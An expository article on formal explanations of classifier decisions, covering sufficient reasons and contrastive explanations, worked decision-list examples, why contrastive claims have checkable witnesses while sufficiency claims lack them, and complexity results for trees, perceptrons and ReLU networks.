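# Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons: which can be checked, how each determines the other, and what safety claims need

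## What are sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "decline". Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are two ways of explaining a classifier's decision about a particular input. A sufficient reason explains why the input was put in its class. It is a set of features whose values guarantee that class, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation explains why the input wasn't put in a different class. It is a set of features whose values could be changed so that the class changes too.

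*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) works through a toy classifier for university admissions. It has four yes/no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has the grades the university expects. The classifier rejects an applicant who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. Her failed exam and poor grades together are a sufficient reason, because the classifier rejects everyone who has both, whatever their work experience and application history. Changing either her exam result or her grades alone would have got her admitted, so each is a contrastive explanation by itself.

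The study of such explanations is called formal explainability. It competes with sampling methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the classifier on many inputs and estimate how much each feature matters. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that these methods come without guarantees, and he cites a case in which the same explanation fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. He advocates the formal approach as well as surveying it, but the difference he describes is real, because a claim that some set of features is a sufficient reason is either true or false of the classifier. It may be hard to find out which. A single input can prove that a change of class is possible, but a sufficiency claim covers every way of filling in the remaining features, and there may be far too many of those to try.

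### The definitions

An input x = (x₁, …, xₘ) has one value for each of the features, which are numbered 1 to m. The domain D is the set of inputs that "every input" and "some input" refer to. For now, D contains every combination of allowed values. (Many authors use "domain" for the allowed values of a single feature and call the whole set "feature space".) The classifier is a function k that assigns a class k(x) to each input x in D. It may be a neural network, a decision tree or a list of rules; the definitions depend only on which class each input gets. The instance v is the input whose classification needs explaining, and c = k(v) is its class.

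For a set X of features, a completion of X is any input in D that matches the instance v on every feature in X. The other features can take any allowed values. If X contains all the features, the only completion is v itself, and if X is empty, every input in D is a completion.

A set X is a *sufficient set* if every completion of X gets the instance's class:

∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → k(x) = c

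A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set from which no feature can drop out without destroying sufficiency.

For the other notion, choose a set Y of features and hold everything outside Y at the instance's values. Y is a *contrastive set* if some input of this kind gets a different class:

∃x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) and k(x) ≠ c

A *contrastive explanation* is a contrastive set that stops being contrastive if any feature is removed. A *witness* for Y is an input x that makes the formula true. It differs from the instance only in features that belong to Y, and it is classified differently.

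The two formulas show that a set of features Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not a sufficient set.

The second definition requires only that some change to the features in a contrastive explanation flips the class, so other changes to the same features may leave the class as it was. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) contains a small classifier that shows this. It has two features with values 0, 1 and 2, and it outputs "plus" when 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1. The instance (2, 0) gets plus, and feature 1 is a contrastive explanation, with witness (0, 0). But lowering feature 1 from 2 to 1 leaves the class at plus, since 2·1 − 0 is still above 1.

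### An example with five features

The same paper by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva contains an example small enough to solve by eye and rich enough to show both kinds of explanation at work. There are five features, each with values 0, 1 and 2, so the domain has 3⁵ = 243 inputs. The classifier is a decision list, an ordered list of rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the class is minus.
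2. Otherwise, if x₃ is not 1, the class is plus.
3. Otherwise, the class is minus.

The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Rule 1 applies, and the class is minus.

An input gets plus only if it does not meet rule 1 and does meet rule 2. For that, x₃ must differ from 1, and so must at least one of x₁ and x₂.

The set {1, 2} is a sufficient reason. Holding features 1 and 2 at the value 1 always triggers rule 1, so all 27 completions get minus. Both features are needed, because (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) gets plus when only feature 2 is fixed, and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gets plus when only feature 1 is fixed. A less obvious sufficient reason is {3}. If x₃ = 1, then either rule 1 applies and gives minus, or rule 2 fails and rule 3 gives minus. All 81 completions of {3} therefore get minus, and the empty set is not sufficient because some inputs get plus. There are no other sufficient reasons, because a set that omits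 feature 3 and also omits feature 1 or feature 2 leaves free the features that must change to reach plus.

There are two contrastive explanations. Changing features 1 and 3 is enough to reach plus, with witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), and so is changing features 2 and 3, with witness (1, 2, 2, 1, 1). Changing a single feature is not enough. If only feature 3 changes, rule 1 still applies, and if only feature 1 or only feature 2 changes, x₃ is still 1 and rule 3 gives minus. There are no other contrastive explanations because any change that reaches plus must include feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2.

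| | Sets of features |
|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {1, 2} and {3} |
| Contrastive explanations | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

Features 4 and 5 appear in no rule and accordingly in no explanation.

### Adding features, and what "minimal" means

A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. Fixing more features only removes completions, and those that remain still have the instance's class. In the example, {1, 2, 4} is sufficient because {1, 2} is.

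A contrastive set also stays contrastive when features are added to it, for the opposite reason. Freeing more features allows more inputs, and the old witness is still among them. The witness need not change every feature in the enlarged set. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives an example with a classifier that has three yes/no features, X, Y and Z, and outputs yes when Z is true and X and Y have the same value. When all three are true, flipping X alone changes the output to no, so {X} is contrastive. {X, Y} is therefore contrastive too, even though flipping both X and Y leaves the output at yes.

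In the five-feature example, 20 of the 32 possible sets of features are sufficient and 12 are contrastive. The table's two minimal sufficient sets and two minimal contrastive sets are enough to produce all the others of their kind by adding features, which is why researchers reduce explanations to minimal sets.

Marques-Silva points out that n tests are enough to show that a sufficient set of n features is minimal, even though the set has 2ⁿ − 1 proper subsets. Each test removes one feature and checks whether the rest are still sufficient. If every removal destroys sufficiency, no smaller subset can be sufficient either, because removing more features cannot restore it. The same shortcut works for contrastive sets.

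A sufficient reason is minimal, but it need not be the shortest one. {1, 2} is a sufficient reason although {3} is shorter, because neither contains the other. A decision can also have many sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 recorded votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each fixed nine of his votes. Someone who shows him one of the 30 tells him something true, but that person, not the classifier, chose which one to show.

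### Where the notions and their names come from

Sufficient reasons have several names, partly because, as Marques-Silva recounts, two research teams arrived at the subject independently. Shih and colleagues defined them in 2018 as "PI-explanations". PI stands for "prime implicant", which in logic is a minimal combination of values that forces a formula to be true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the same notion in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. The name "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Darwiche and Hirth then introduced "sufficient reason" as a new name for PI-explanations. Some writers use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, minimal or not.

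Contrastive explanations have older roots in philosophy and the social sciences. Miller observed that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) started from this observation in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, turned it into the formal definition above, and proved that the complete list of either kind of explanation determines the complete list of the other.

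Miller's questioner has a particular alternative in mind, but the formula allows any class other than c. This makes no difference with two classes, but with three it can. An applicant who asks why the bank did not approve her loan learns little from a change that would have moved her file from "decline" to "refer to a clerk". As Ignatiev and Marques-Silva note, this is simple to fix by requiring the witness to be in one specific class instead of any class other than c.

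| Term | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | Weak abductive explanation, weak AXp |
| Sufficient reason | Abductive explanation (AXp), PI-explanation, prime-implicant explanation |
| Contrastive set | Weak contrastive explanation, weak CXp |
| Contrastive explanation | CXp, "necessary reason" in some papers |

"Necessary reason" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two definitions. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses it for contrastive explanations. Under Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 definition, a decision has a necessary reason only when it has exactly one sufficient reason, and that sufficient reason is the necessary reason. The instance in the five-feature example has two necessary reasons by the 2022 definition and none by the 2020 definition.

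Counterfactual explanations also differ from contrastive explanations, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) draws on the account of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the closest situations in which A holds. Applied to classifiers, with distance measured by the number of features that differ, this account gives an explanation built from all the nearest inputs of another class. The five-feature example has eight such inputs, each differing from the instance in two features. A contrastive explanation requires only one witness, which need not be among the nearest.

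### Certificates, NP and coNP

A certificate lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search that produced it. The certificate is short if its length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the question, and the check is quick if its running time is bounded in the same way. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose yes-answers have short certificates that a checker can verify quickly, and coNP is the class whose no-answers have such certificates.

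Satisfiability and unsatisfiability are the standard example of such a pair. A formula built from true/false variables is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes it true. For example, setting b to true satisfies "(a or b) and (not-a or b)", which anyone can confirm by substituting the value. The assignment is the certificate, and it is only as long as the list of variables, so deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is in NP.

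Adding a third condition, "and not-b", makes the formula unsatisfiable. Showing this means excluding all four assignments, and with 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sometimes a short argument can replace the enumeration. Here the third condition makes b false, the first then makes a true, and the second makes a false, which is a contradiction. But nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists, since it would make NP and coNP the same class. The question "is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short certificate, a satisfying assignment.

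Both classes describe worst cases, so membership in either doesn't determine whether a particular formula will be hard to decide in practice. Marques-Silva reports that modern satisfiability solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

Questions about classifiers can also be in NP or coNP. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that the question of whether a decision list ever outputs a given class is in NP, because one can guess an input, run the list on it, and check the class. The same argument works for any classifier that is quick to run. For such a classifier, "Is Y a contrastive set?" is in NP, with the witness as certificate. "Is X a sufficient set?" is in coNP, because one completion with a different class proves that the answer is no.

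## Why does one input settle a contrastive claim?

A set of features is contrastive if an input of a certain kind exists, so producing one such input proves the claim. Suppose that a tool names a set Y for the instance v and supplies a witness x. Checking it takes three steps:

1. Confirm that x lies in the domain.
2. Compare x with v on every feature outside Y. The two must agree on all of them.
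3. Run the classifier on x. The class must differ from c, the class of the instance.

In the five-feature decision list, the claim that {1, 3} is contrastive for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) can be checked with the witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1). The witness's values are all 0 or 1, which the domain allows, and it matches the instance on features 2, 4 and 5, the ones outside {1, 3}. Rule 1 doesn't apply to it because x₁ is 0, but Rule 2 does because x₃ is 0, so its class is plus. The instance got minus, so {1, 3} is contrastive. The check takes a handful of comparisons and one run of the classifier, or two if the checker also confirms the instance's class. With 5,000 features it would take thousands of comparisons but still only one run.

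The first step requires checkers to agree on the domain. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) points out that contrastive explanations computed without background knowledge are correct only if every combination of feature values is possible, so a checker with a narrower domain may reject a witness that another checker accepts.

A witness that passes proves the claim, but one that fails does not refute it. Nine inputs match the instance on features 2, 4 and 5. Four of them get plus, and the other five, including (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), get minus. So (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) fails as a witness for {1, 3}, but the claim is still true because any of the four plus inputs would prove it. The checker can reject a failed witness, but finding out whether another would pass requires a search, which can be hard.

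### No need to trust the finder

The check is the same whether the witness came from a lucky guess, a buggy program or someone with an interest in the result. This is useful because the programs that search for such inputs have bugs. A neural network verifier either finds an input at which the network violates a stated property or reports that none exists. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that verifiers are as prone to error as other software, and that rounding in their calculations can lead to wrong conclusions. A violating input is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a report that none exists normally comes with nothing comparable to check.

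To test a contrastive claim about Y, a verifier holds every feature outside Y at the instance's value, lets the features in Y vary, and checks whether the class is always c. Any counterexample is a witness for Y.

Verifiers compete every year, and the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that claims a violation, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its answer counts as correct exactly if its counterexample passes the check. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Tools may also report the network's output on their counterexample, but the organisers discard this and recompute it from the input.

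The contrastive claim can come from the classifier itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025 on short descriptions of people or houses. In one task, a model had to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, then revise the description so that it would have predicted the opposite. The researchers submitted each revised description in a new conversation because seeing the original prediction could have biased the model. On average across the models, 97% of the revisions in the income task changed the prediction, but 36% did when the instructions asked for the smallest edit that would change it. Most of the claims made under that instruction were therefore false, and one further run of the model was enough to show that each of these was false.

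### The same model, run in the same way

The checker must be able to run the model that made the decision, but doesn't need to see inside it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, work with image classifiers that they can only query. In one of their examples, a standard network, ResNet50, labels a photograph "ladybug", but changes the label to "leaf beetle" when a certain set of pixels is masked. One query on the masked picture proves the set contrastive, provided that the domain includes partly masked pictures. A checker who queries a model through someone else's service depends on the operator to run the model that made the original decision.

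Computers round the numbers in a neural network's calculation, so the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the operations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample, replayed on different hardware, could produce a different output and no longer violate the property. The organisers scored that year's results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

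Allowing a tolerance on the input is risky because it changes the question. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and both features range from 0 to 0.5. No input gets "yes", so no set of features is contrastive for any instance. Yet a checker that allows values to exceed their range by 0.001 would accept (0.501, 0.5) as a witness. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore required inputs to meet the specification exactly, and they ran the networks in one fixed software environment. They kept a tolerance of 0.0001 for the outputs. A tool still earned full points for a counterexample that passed only with this tolerance, but that counterexample couldn't count against a tool that had reported that none exists. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs extremely close to a boundary, the verdict still depends on the software.

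Witnesses that only narrowly change the decision are common. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to find witnesses for the decisions of small neural networks. They required the new class to beat the old one by a score margin of at least 0.0001, and 35.1% of the witnesses had roughly that minimum margin. They re-ran every witness on the original network. They also describe a remedy for narrow margins, which is to have the solver find the witness with the widest margin once Y is settled. This works because any witness for Y proves the same claim, and it took an average of 4 milliseconds per instance.

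### What the witness leaves unproved

The witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) proves that {1, 3} is a contrastive set. To be a contrastive explanation, {1, 3} must also be minimal, meaning that neither {1} nor {3} is contrastive by itself.

The set {2, 3, 4, 5} is sufficient if and only if changing feature 1 alone cannot flip the class. The same holds for {1, 2, 4, 5} and feature 3. Both sufficiency claims are about every completion, so no single input proves either. Here each set leaves one feature free and has only three completions, so a checker can run them all and confirm that the class is always minus. This soon becomes infeasible as the contrastive explanation grows. To prove that an explanation of ten features with ten values each is minimal, a checker must establish ten sufficiency claims, each covering a billion completions.

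If a contrastive explanation has only one feature, the witness also proves that it is minimal, because the only smaller set is empty and changing nothing cannot change the class. Such explanations are common. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, on data with 7 to 60 features, the median contrastive explanation had one feature, although the largest for the neural networks had 25.

A witness can also disprove minimality. If it leaves some feature in Y unchanged, the features it changes already form a smaller contrastive set, with the same witness. If the tool had claimed that {1, 3, 4} was a contrastive explanation and offered (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), the checker would see that feature 4 keeps its value and remove it from the set. So every witness for a minimal set changes every feature in the set. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proves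 this for features that are concepts in a vision model's internal representation of an image, where a user can either keep or erase each concept. Because there are only these two options, a minimal set has just one possible witness, the representation with all the concepts in the set erased, and one run settles whether it works.

For sufficient reasons, sufficiency is the hard part to check and minimality is the easy part, which is the reverse of contrastive explanations. The claim that {1, 2} is sufficient covers all 27 of its completions, but two inputs are enough to prove that it is minimal. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) rules out {1}, and (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which is also the witness for {1, 3}, rules out {2}.

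| Claim | What witnesses prove | What requires every completion |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} is a contrastive explanation | {1, 3} is contrastive: (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} are sufficient |
| {1, 2} is a sufficient reason | {1} and {2} are not sufficient: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | {1, 2} is sufficient |

Both kinds of explanation therefore have an existential half, which witnesses can prove, and a universal half, which they cannot. Complexity theory has a class for questions of this form. A question is in DP if its answer is yes exactly when an NP question and a coNP question both have the answer yes. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that deciding whether a set is a sufficient reason is DP-complete for random forests, which means that it is as hard as any question in DP. (A random forest is a collection of decision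 trees that vote on the class.)

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof starts from a problem already known to be DP-complete. A formula lists n alternatives, each a combination of true/false values, and is true if at least one alternative holds. The problem is to decide whether a given combination of values guarantees that the formula is true, and would no longer do so if any value were removed. For each alternative, they build a tree that votes yes exactly when the alternative holds, and they add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. If at least one alternative holds, yes gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes and wins. If none holds, it gets n − 1 votes and loses. The forest's output therefore always matches the formula's, so a quick way of recognising the forest's sufficient reasons would also solve the original problem quickly.

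Kelly and Chockler instead state that deciding either kind of explanation is coNP-complete. This is plausible for contrastive explanations with two-valued features, since a single run settles the existential half. For sufficient reasons, it is hard to reconcile with the theorem that the problem is DP-complete for random forests, because a DP-complete problem can be in coNP only if NP and coNP are equal. The random-forest proof is short and explicit, so DP is the safer answer.

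### Why one feature at a time is enough

The shortcut of removing one feature at a time works because each witness rules out many sets. Suppose a sufficient set has 20 features, and a witness agrees with the instance on 19 of them but gets another class. The witness also agrees with the instance on every subset of those 19, so none of those 524,288 subsets is sufficient. Twenty such witnesses, each for a different missing feature, rule out every proper subset.

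If a set Y is contrastive, a witness for any smaller set inside Y is also a witness for Y with some single feature removed. Ruling out the sets that leave out just one feature therefore rules out every smaller set inside Y.

Marques-Silva traces the shortcut to monotonicity, the fact that adding features never destroys sufficiency or contrastiveness. Some definitions lack this property. Under one notion in Kelly and Chockler, a patch of pixels is sufficient if the class stays the same when all the other pixels are masked with a fixed value. A small patch of the ladybug photograph passes this test, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the class to "adolescent newt". So a patch may fail the test while a smaller patch inside it passes, and removing pixels one at a time can miss the smaller one. One run still settles whether a patch is sufficient, but whether it is minimal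 depends on all its subsets. Kelly and Chockler cite an earlier proof that deciding whether a patch is both sufficient and minimal is coNP-complete.

### Checking three counterfactual tools

Several popular tools look for an input that resembles the instance but gets a different class. They present this input as the explanation, but it is also a witness for the set of features it changes, so the same check applies. Ignatiev and colleagues tested three of these tools. DiCE, in the configuration they used, samples random changes and then tries to undo the unnecessary ones. Growing Spheres samples inputs at increasing distances from the instance. Wachter's method uses optimisation to balance closeness to the instance against the probability of the desired class.

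The test covered 3,755 decisions from 21 public datasets. The researchers used two classifiers for each dataset, an XGBoost model, which adds up the scores of many decision trees, and a small neural network. They ran the classifier again on every input that a tool returned, and counted the input only if the classifier gave it the required class and all its values lay within the ranges observed in the data.

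| Tool | Verified inputs, XGBoost (of 3,755) | Verified inputs, neural networks (of 3,755) |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,754 | 3,755 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3,692 |
| Wachter's method | 3,461 | 3,357 |

That makes 756 failures in 22,530 attempts, or about 3%, but this average is a poor guide to any particular output. Wachter's method accounts for 692 of the failures, including 381 on a single dataset, threeOf9. It succeeded there for only 9 of 200 decisions with XGBoost and 10 of 200 with the neural network. A user who relied on the method's overall success rate of about 90% would have been badly wrong on that dataset. Checking an input takes one run of the classifier, while Wachter's method took an average of 41 seconds per decision to search for one with XGBoost.

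The exact solvers found a contrastive explanation for all 3,755 decisions with both types of classifier, so we can learn little about the classifiers from the tool's failures. On threeOf9, contrastive explanations had an average size of 1.00, so changing one feature was typically enough to flip the class, but the tool still missed it.

An input can pass the check without singling out the features that matter. On sonar, a dataset with 60 features, the verified inputs from Wachter's method changed 59.4 features on average with XGBoost, while the contrastive explanations for the same decisions averaged 4.4. The method minimises the total size of the changes, and many tiny changes can add up to less than a few large ones. Each verified input proves that some set of features is contrastive, but a set of 59 features out of 60 gives the user almost no information. DiCE did much better. With the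 neural networks, its inputs changed fewer features than the contrastive explanation in about a fifth of cases. This is possible because a contrastive explanation is minimal only in the sense that no feature can be removed from it, and a different set may be smaller.

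## Why does a sufficiency claim lack a short witness?

The obvious way to check that a set of features is sufficient is to run the classifier on every completion. For {3} in the five-feature decision list, that takes 81 runs. Each additional free yes/no feature doubles the number of runs. With 30 free yes/no features, there are 2³⁰ completions, just over a billion, which would take 18 minutes at a million classifications a second. With 60, it would take about 36,500 years. If a free feature can take any real value in a range, there are infinitely many completions.

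We can show that {3} is sufficient without 81 runs, though, because the argument from the three rules takes only one sentence. So some true sufficiency claims have short proofs, but for neural networks there is almost certainly no form of proof that stays short for all of them.

### Hiding a formula inside a classifier

Take any formula f built from true/false variables, and make a classifier with one yes/no feature for each variable and one extra feature z. Its output is

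k(x, z) = f(x) and z

Let the instance have the value 0 everywhere. Because z is 0, the classifier outputs "no", whatever f is.

Every input is a completion of the empty set of features, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when the classifier outputs "no" on every input. Inputs with z = 0 always get "no", and inputs with z = 1 get f(x), so the empty set is sufficient exactly when f is unsatisfiable. The set of all features is contrastive exactly when some input gets "yes", that is, when f is satisfiable.

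An example is the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" with the instance (a, b, z) = (0, 0, 0). The input (0, 1, 1) gets "yes", so it is a witness for the full set, and its first two values satisfy the formula. Adding the condition "and not-b" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so no input gets "yes" and the empty set becomes sufficient.

The empty set may seem an odd explanation, so we can add a feature w to get a nonempty one. Let the classifier output "(f(x) and z) or w", and let w be 0 in the instance. Holding w at 0 gives back the earlier classifier, while leaving it free always allows a "yes". So {w} is a sufficient reason exactly when f is unsatisfiable.

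### Building the formula from neurons

This argument applies to any kind of classifier that can compute arbitrary formulas. Neural networks with ReLU neurons can. A ReLU neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, then adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how such neurons reproduce the logical connectives when their inputs are 0 or 1:

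- "not a" is relu(1 − a).
- "a₁ and … and aₙ" is relu(a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)).
- "or" takes three steps: negate the inputs, join them with "and", and negate the result.

The inputs to the "and" neuron sum to n only if all n of them are 1, and then the neuron outputs 1. Otherwise the value before the ReLU is 0 or less, so the output is 0. For "a or b" with a = 0 and b = 1, the negated inputs are 1 and 0, the "and" neuron computes relu(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the last negation turns this into 1, the correct value.

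Extra neurons copy values unchanged through layers where the formula requires no operation on them, and a final threshold converts the result into a class. The network's size is polynomial in the size of the formula, so a computer can construct it quickly.

Barceló and colleagues don't use the feature z. They start from the question of whether a formula is true under every assignment, and they run the network once on the all-zero input. If it outputs "no", the formula is not always true. If it outputs "yes", the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is sufficient.

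The neurons above behave like logical connectives only at 0 and 1, but many networks take real numbers as inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification over real inputs is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. The construction leaves a fixed gap between the outputs in the two cases, so the difficulty does not come from rounding. The same proof uses fractions of polynomial length, so a witness does not need endlessly many digits.

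### What follows for certificates

A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in coNP into it. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, and the construction above translates it into a question about sufficiency, so checking whether a set is sufficient is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks. By the same construction, deciding whether a set is contrastive is NP-complete if nobody supplies the witness. Finding a witness is therefore as hard as satisfiability, even though checking one is quick.

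Suppose every true sufficiency claim about a ReLU network had a certificate that was short and quick to check. One could then prove a formula unsatisfiable by building its network and attaching the certificate for the empty set. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, so NP and coNP would be equal. The claim that sufficiency lacks a short witness therefore depends on the common but unproven belief that NP and coNP differ.

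People who work on verification usually describe their problem as NP-complete. This is consistent with a sufficiency claim lacking a short witness, because their problem is to decide whether a violation exists, and a sufficiency claim is the answer "no". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says proving safety is harder than proving a violation, because a safety proof is more complicated and needs a more complicated program to check it.

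The same computation decides whether Y is contrastive and whether the features outside Y are sufficient. If a verifier finds no violation after ten hours, a sceptic without a proof would have to repeat the ten-hour computation to check the result.

### Searching for a small explanation

People generally want an explanation with few features, and the two kinds differ further under this requirement. A small contrastive set is a set Y of at most k features such that changing only features in Y can give the instance another class. To show that one exists, it is enough to find an input of another class that differs from the instance in at most k features, because Y can be the list of those features. A single input is therefore a proof, so deciding whether a small contrastive set exists is in NP.

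Barceló and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether k or fewer changes to an instance can flip a multilayer network's output. They do this by translating a well-known graph problem, which can be pictured as placing guards in a building. Each guard stands at a junction and watches all the corridors that meet there, and the problem is to decide whether k guards can watch every corridor. Their formula has one variable per junction and gives "yes" when every corridor has a guard at one end or both. The original instance has no guards, so it gets "no", and the fewest changes that produce a "yes" is the fewest guards that can watch every corridor. For three corridors that form a triangle, this number is two.

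A small sufficient set exists if there is a set X of at most k features such that every completion of X gets the instance's class. The quantifiers "there is" and "every" can't be combined into one. No single input reveals X, and anyone given X still has to check that it is sufficient, which is itself coNP-complete. Such questions belong to Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if the checker could also consult a solver that instantly answered any NP question. For multilayer networks the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is among the hardest in that class.

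The proof starts from a formula that is true if at least one of several alternatives holds. Umans had shown that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether at most k of the values in the last alternative are enough to guarantee that the formula is true. Translating this problem directly into a network fails because the instance must give a value to every variable, including those the last alternative doesn't mention, and a short sufficient set could use one of these. Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own private versions of the unmentioned variables, and requiring all the copies to be true. A set of k features cannot include private variables from all k + 1 copies, so values from the last alternative alone must guarantee at least one copy.

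This extra difficulty comes from asking for the fewest features. Someone who can check sufficiency can find a sufficient reason by dropping features one at a time, though it may not be the shortest.

### Three kinds of model

The results for multilayer networks are one column of a table by Barceló and colleagues for models with yes/no features. "Polynomial" means the running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the model.

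| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can at most k changes flip the class? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions get "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

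A decision diagram is a flowchart of tests on single features that ends in a class. Its branches may rejoin; if they never do, it is a decision tree. The table covers diagrams in which no path tests the same feature twice. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, we delete every branch that contradicts the instance's values for those features. The set is sufficient if every endpoint still reachable has the instance's class. This check relies on the rule against repeated tests, which ensures that some input follows each remaining path.

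An algorithm can compute the fewest changes that flip the class by working from the endpoints upward. At each test, it records how many of the instance's values must change from that test onward to reach the other class. It counts completions in a similar way, by adding the counts from the branches below each test.

Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder, even for decision trees. The problem is in NP because a proposed set can be checked quickly, so the set itself serves as a certificate. To show that the problem is NP-complete, Barceló and colleagues start from a graph whose arrows never form a loop and ask whether k of its points can dominate it, meaning that every other point has an arrow coming in from one of the k. They build a tree with one feature per point, which tests the points against the direction of the arrows. At the first point with value 0, the tree outputs "yes" only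 if some point with an arrow to it has value 1. If every point has value 1, the tree also outputs "yes".

The instance is 1 everywhere. If a set leaves a point undominated, meaning it contains neither that point nor any point with an arrow to it, a completion can make the tree stop at that point and output "no". So the sufficient sets are exactly the dominating ones.

A perceptron gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features whose value is 1, and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 3, and the instance is (1, 1, 1). We can check whether {1} is sufficient by setting each free feature to the value that gives the lower total, which is 0 here. The resulting input, (1, 0, 0), has a total of 3, so the output is "yes". All other completions of {1} have higher totals, so this one run proves that {1} is sufficient.

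A single input settles the sufficiency claim here, but only because the checker knows the weights and knows that the perceptron just adds them up. A checker who could only query the model could not use that input to prove anything about the other completions.

Ranking the features by influence finds both the smallest change that flips the answer and the smallest sufficient set. Changing the most influential feature leaves a total of 3, so the answer stays "yes", but changing the two most influential leaves a total of 1 and flips it. Fixing features in order of influence until the worst completion still gives "yes" produces the smallest sufficient set.

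Counting is different because it depends on every completion, not only the worst one. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. For perceptrons, the proof starts from counting how many selections of items stay within a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues add that counting becomes manageable if the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and that good approximations are quick to compute whatever the weights. Under the usual assumptions, neither result holds for multilayer networks.

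Translating a network into a decision diagram would make sufficiency quick to check. But a method that translated every network quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly, so translating some networks presumably takes a very long time or produces a very large diagram.

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. By this measure, multilayer networks are the least interpretable, and the other two kinds can't be ranked against each other because each is easier on one question and harder on another. The researchers acknowledge that the measure concerns what a computer can work out. A person may still not understand a sufficient reason that takes a millisecond to compute.

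### Easy and hard questions about one tree

Decision trees help test how far the asymmetry extends, because both kinds of claim are quick to check there. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that an algorithm can list all the contrastive explanations of a tree's decision in polynomial time. For each endpoint with the other class, the features on which the instance departs from the path to that endpoint form one candidate. Discarding every candidate that contains a smaller candidate leaves exactly the contrastive explanations, so there are never more explanations than endpoints.

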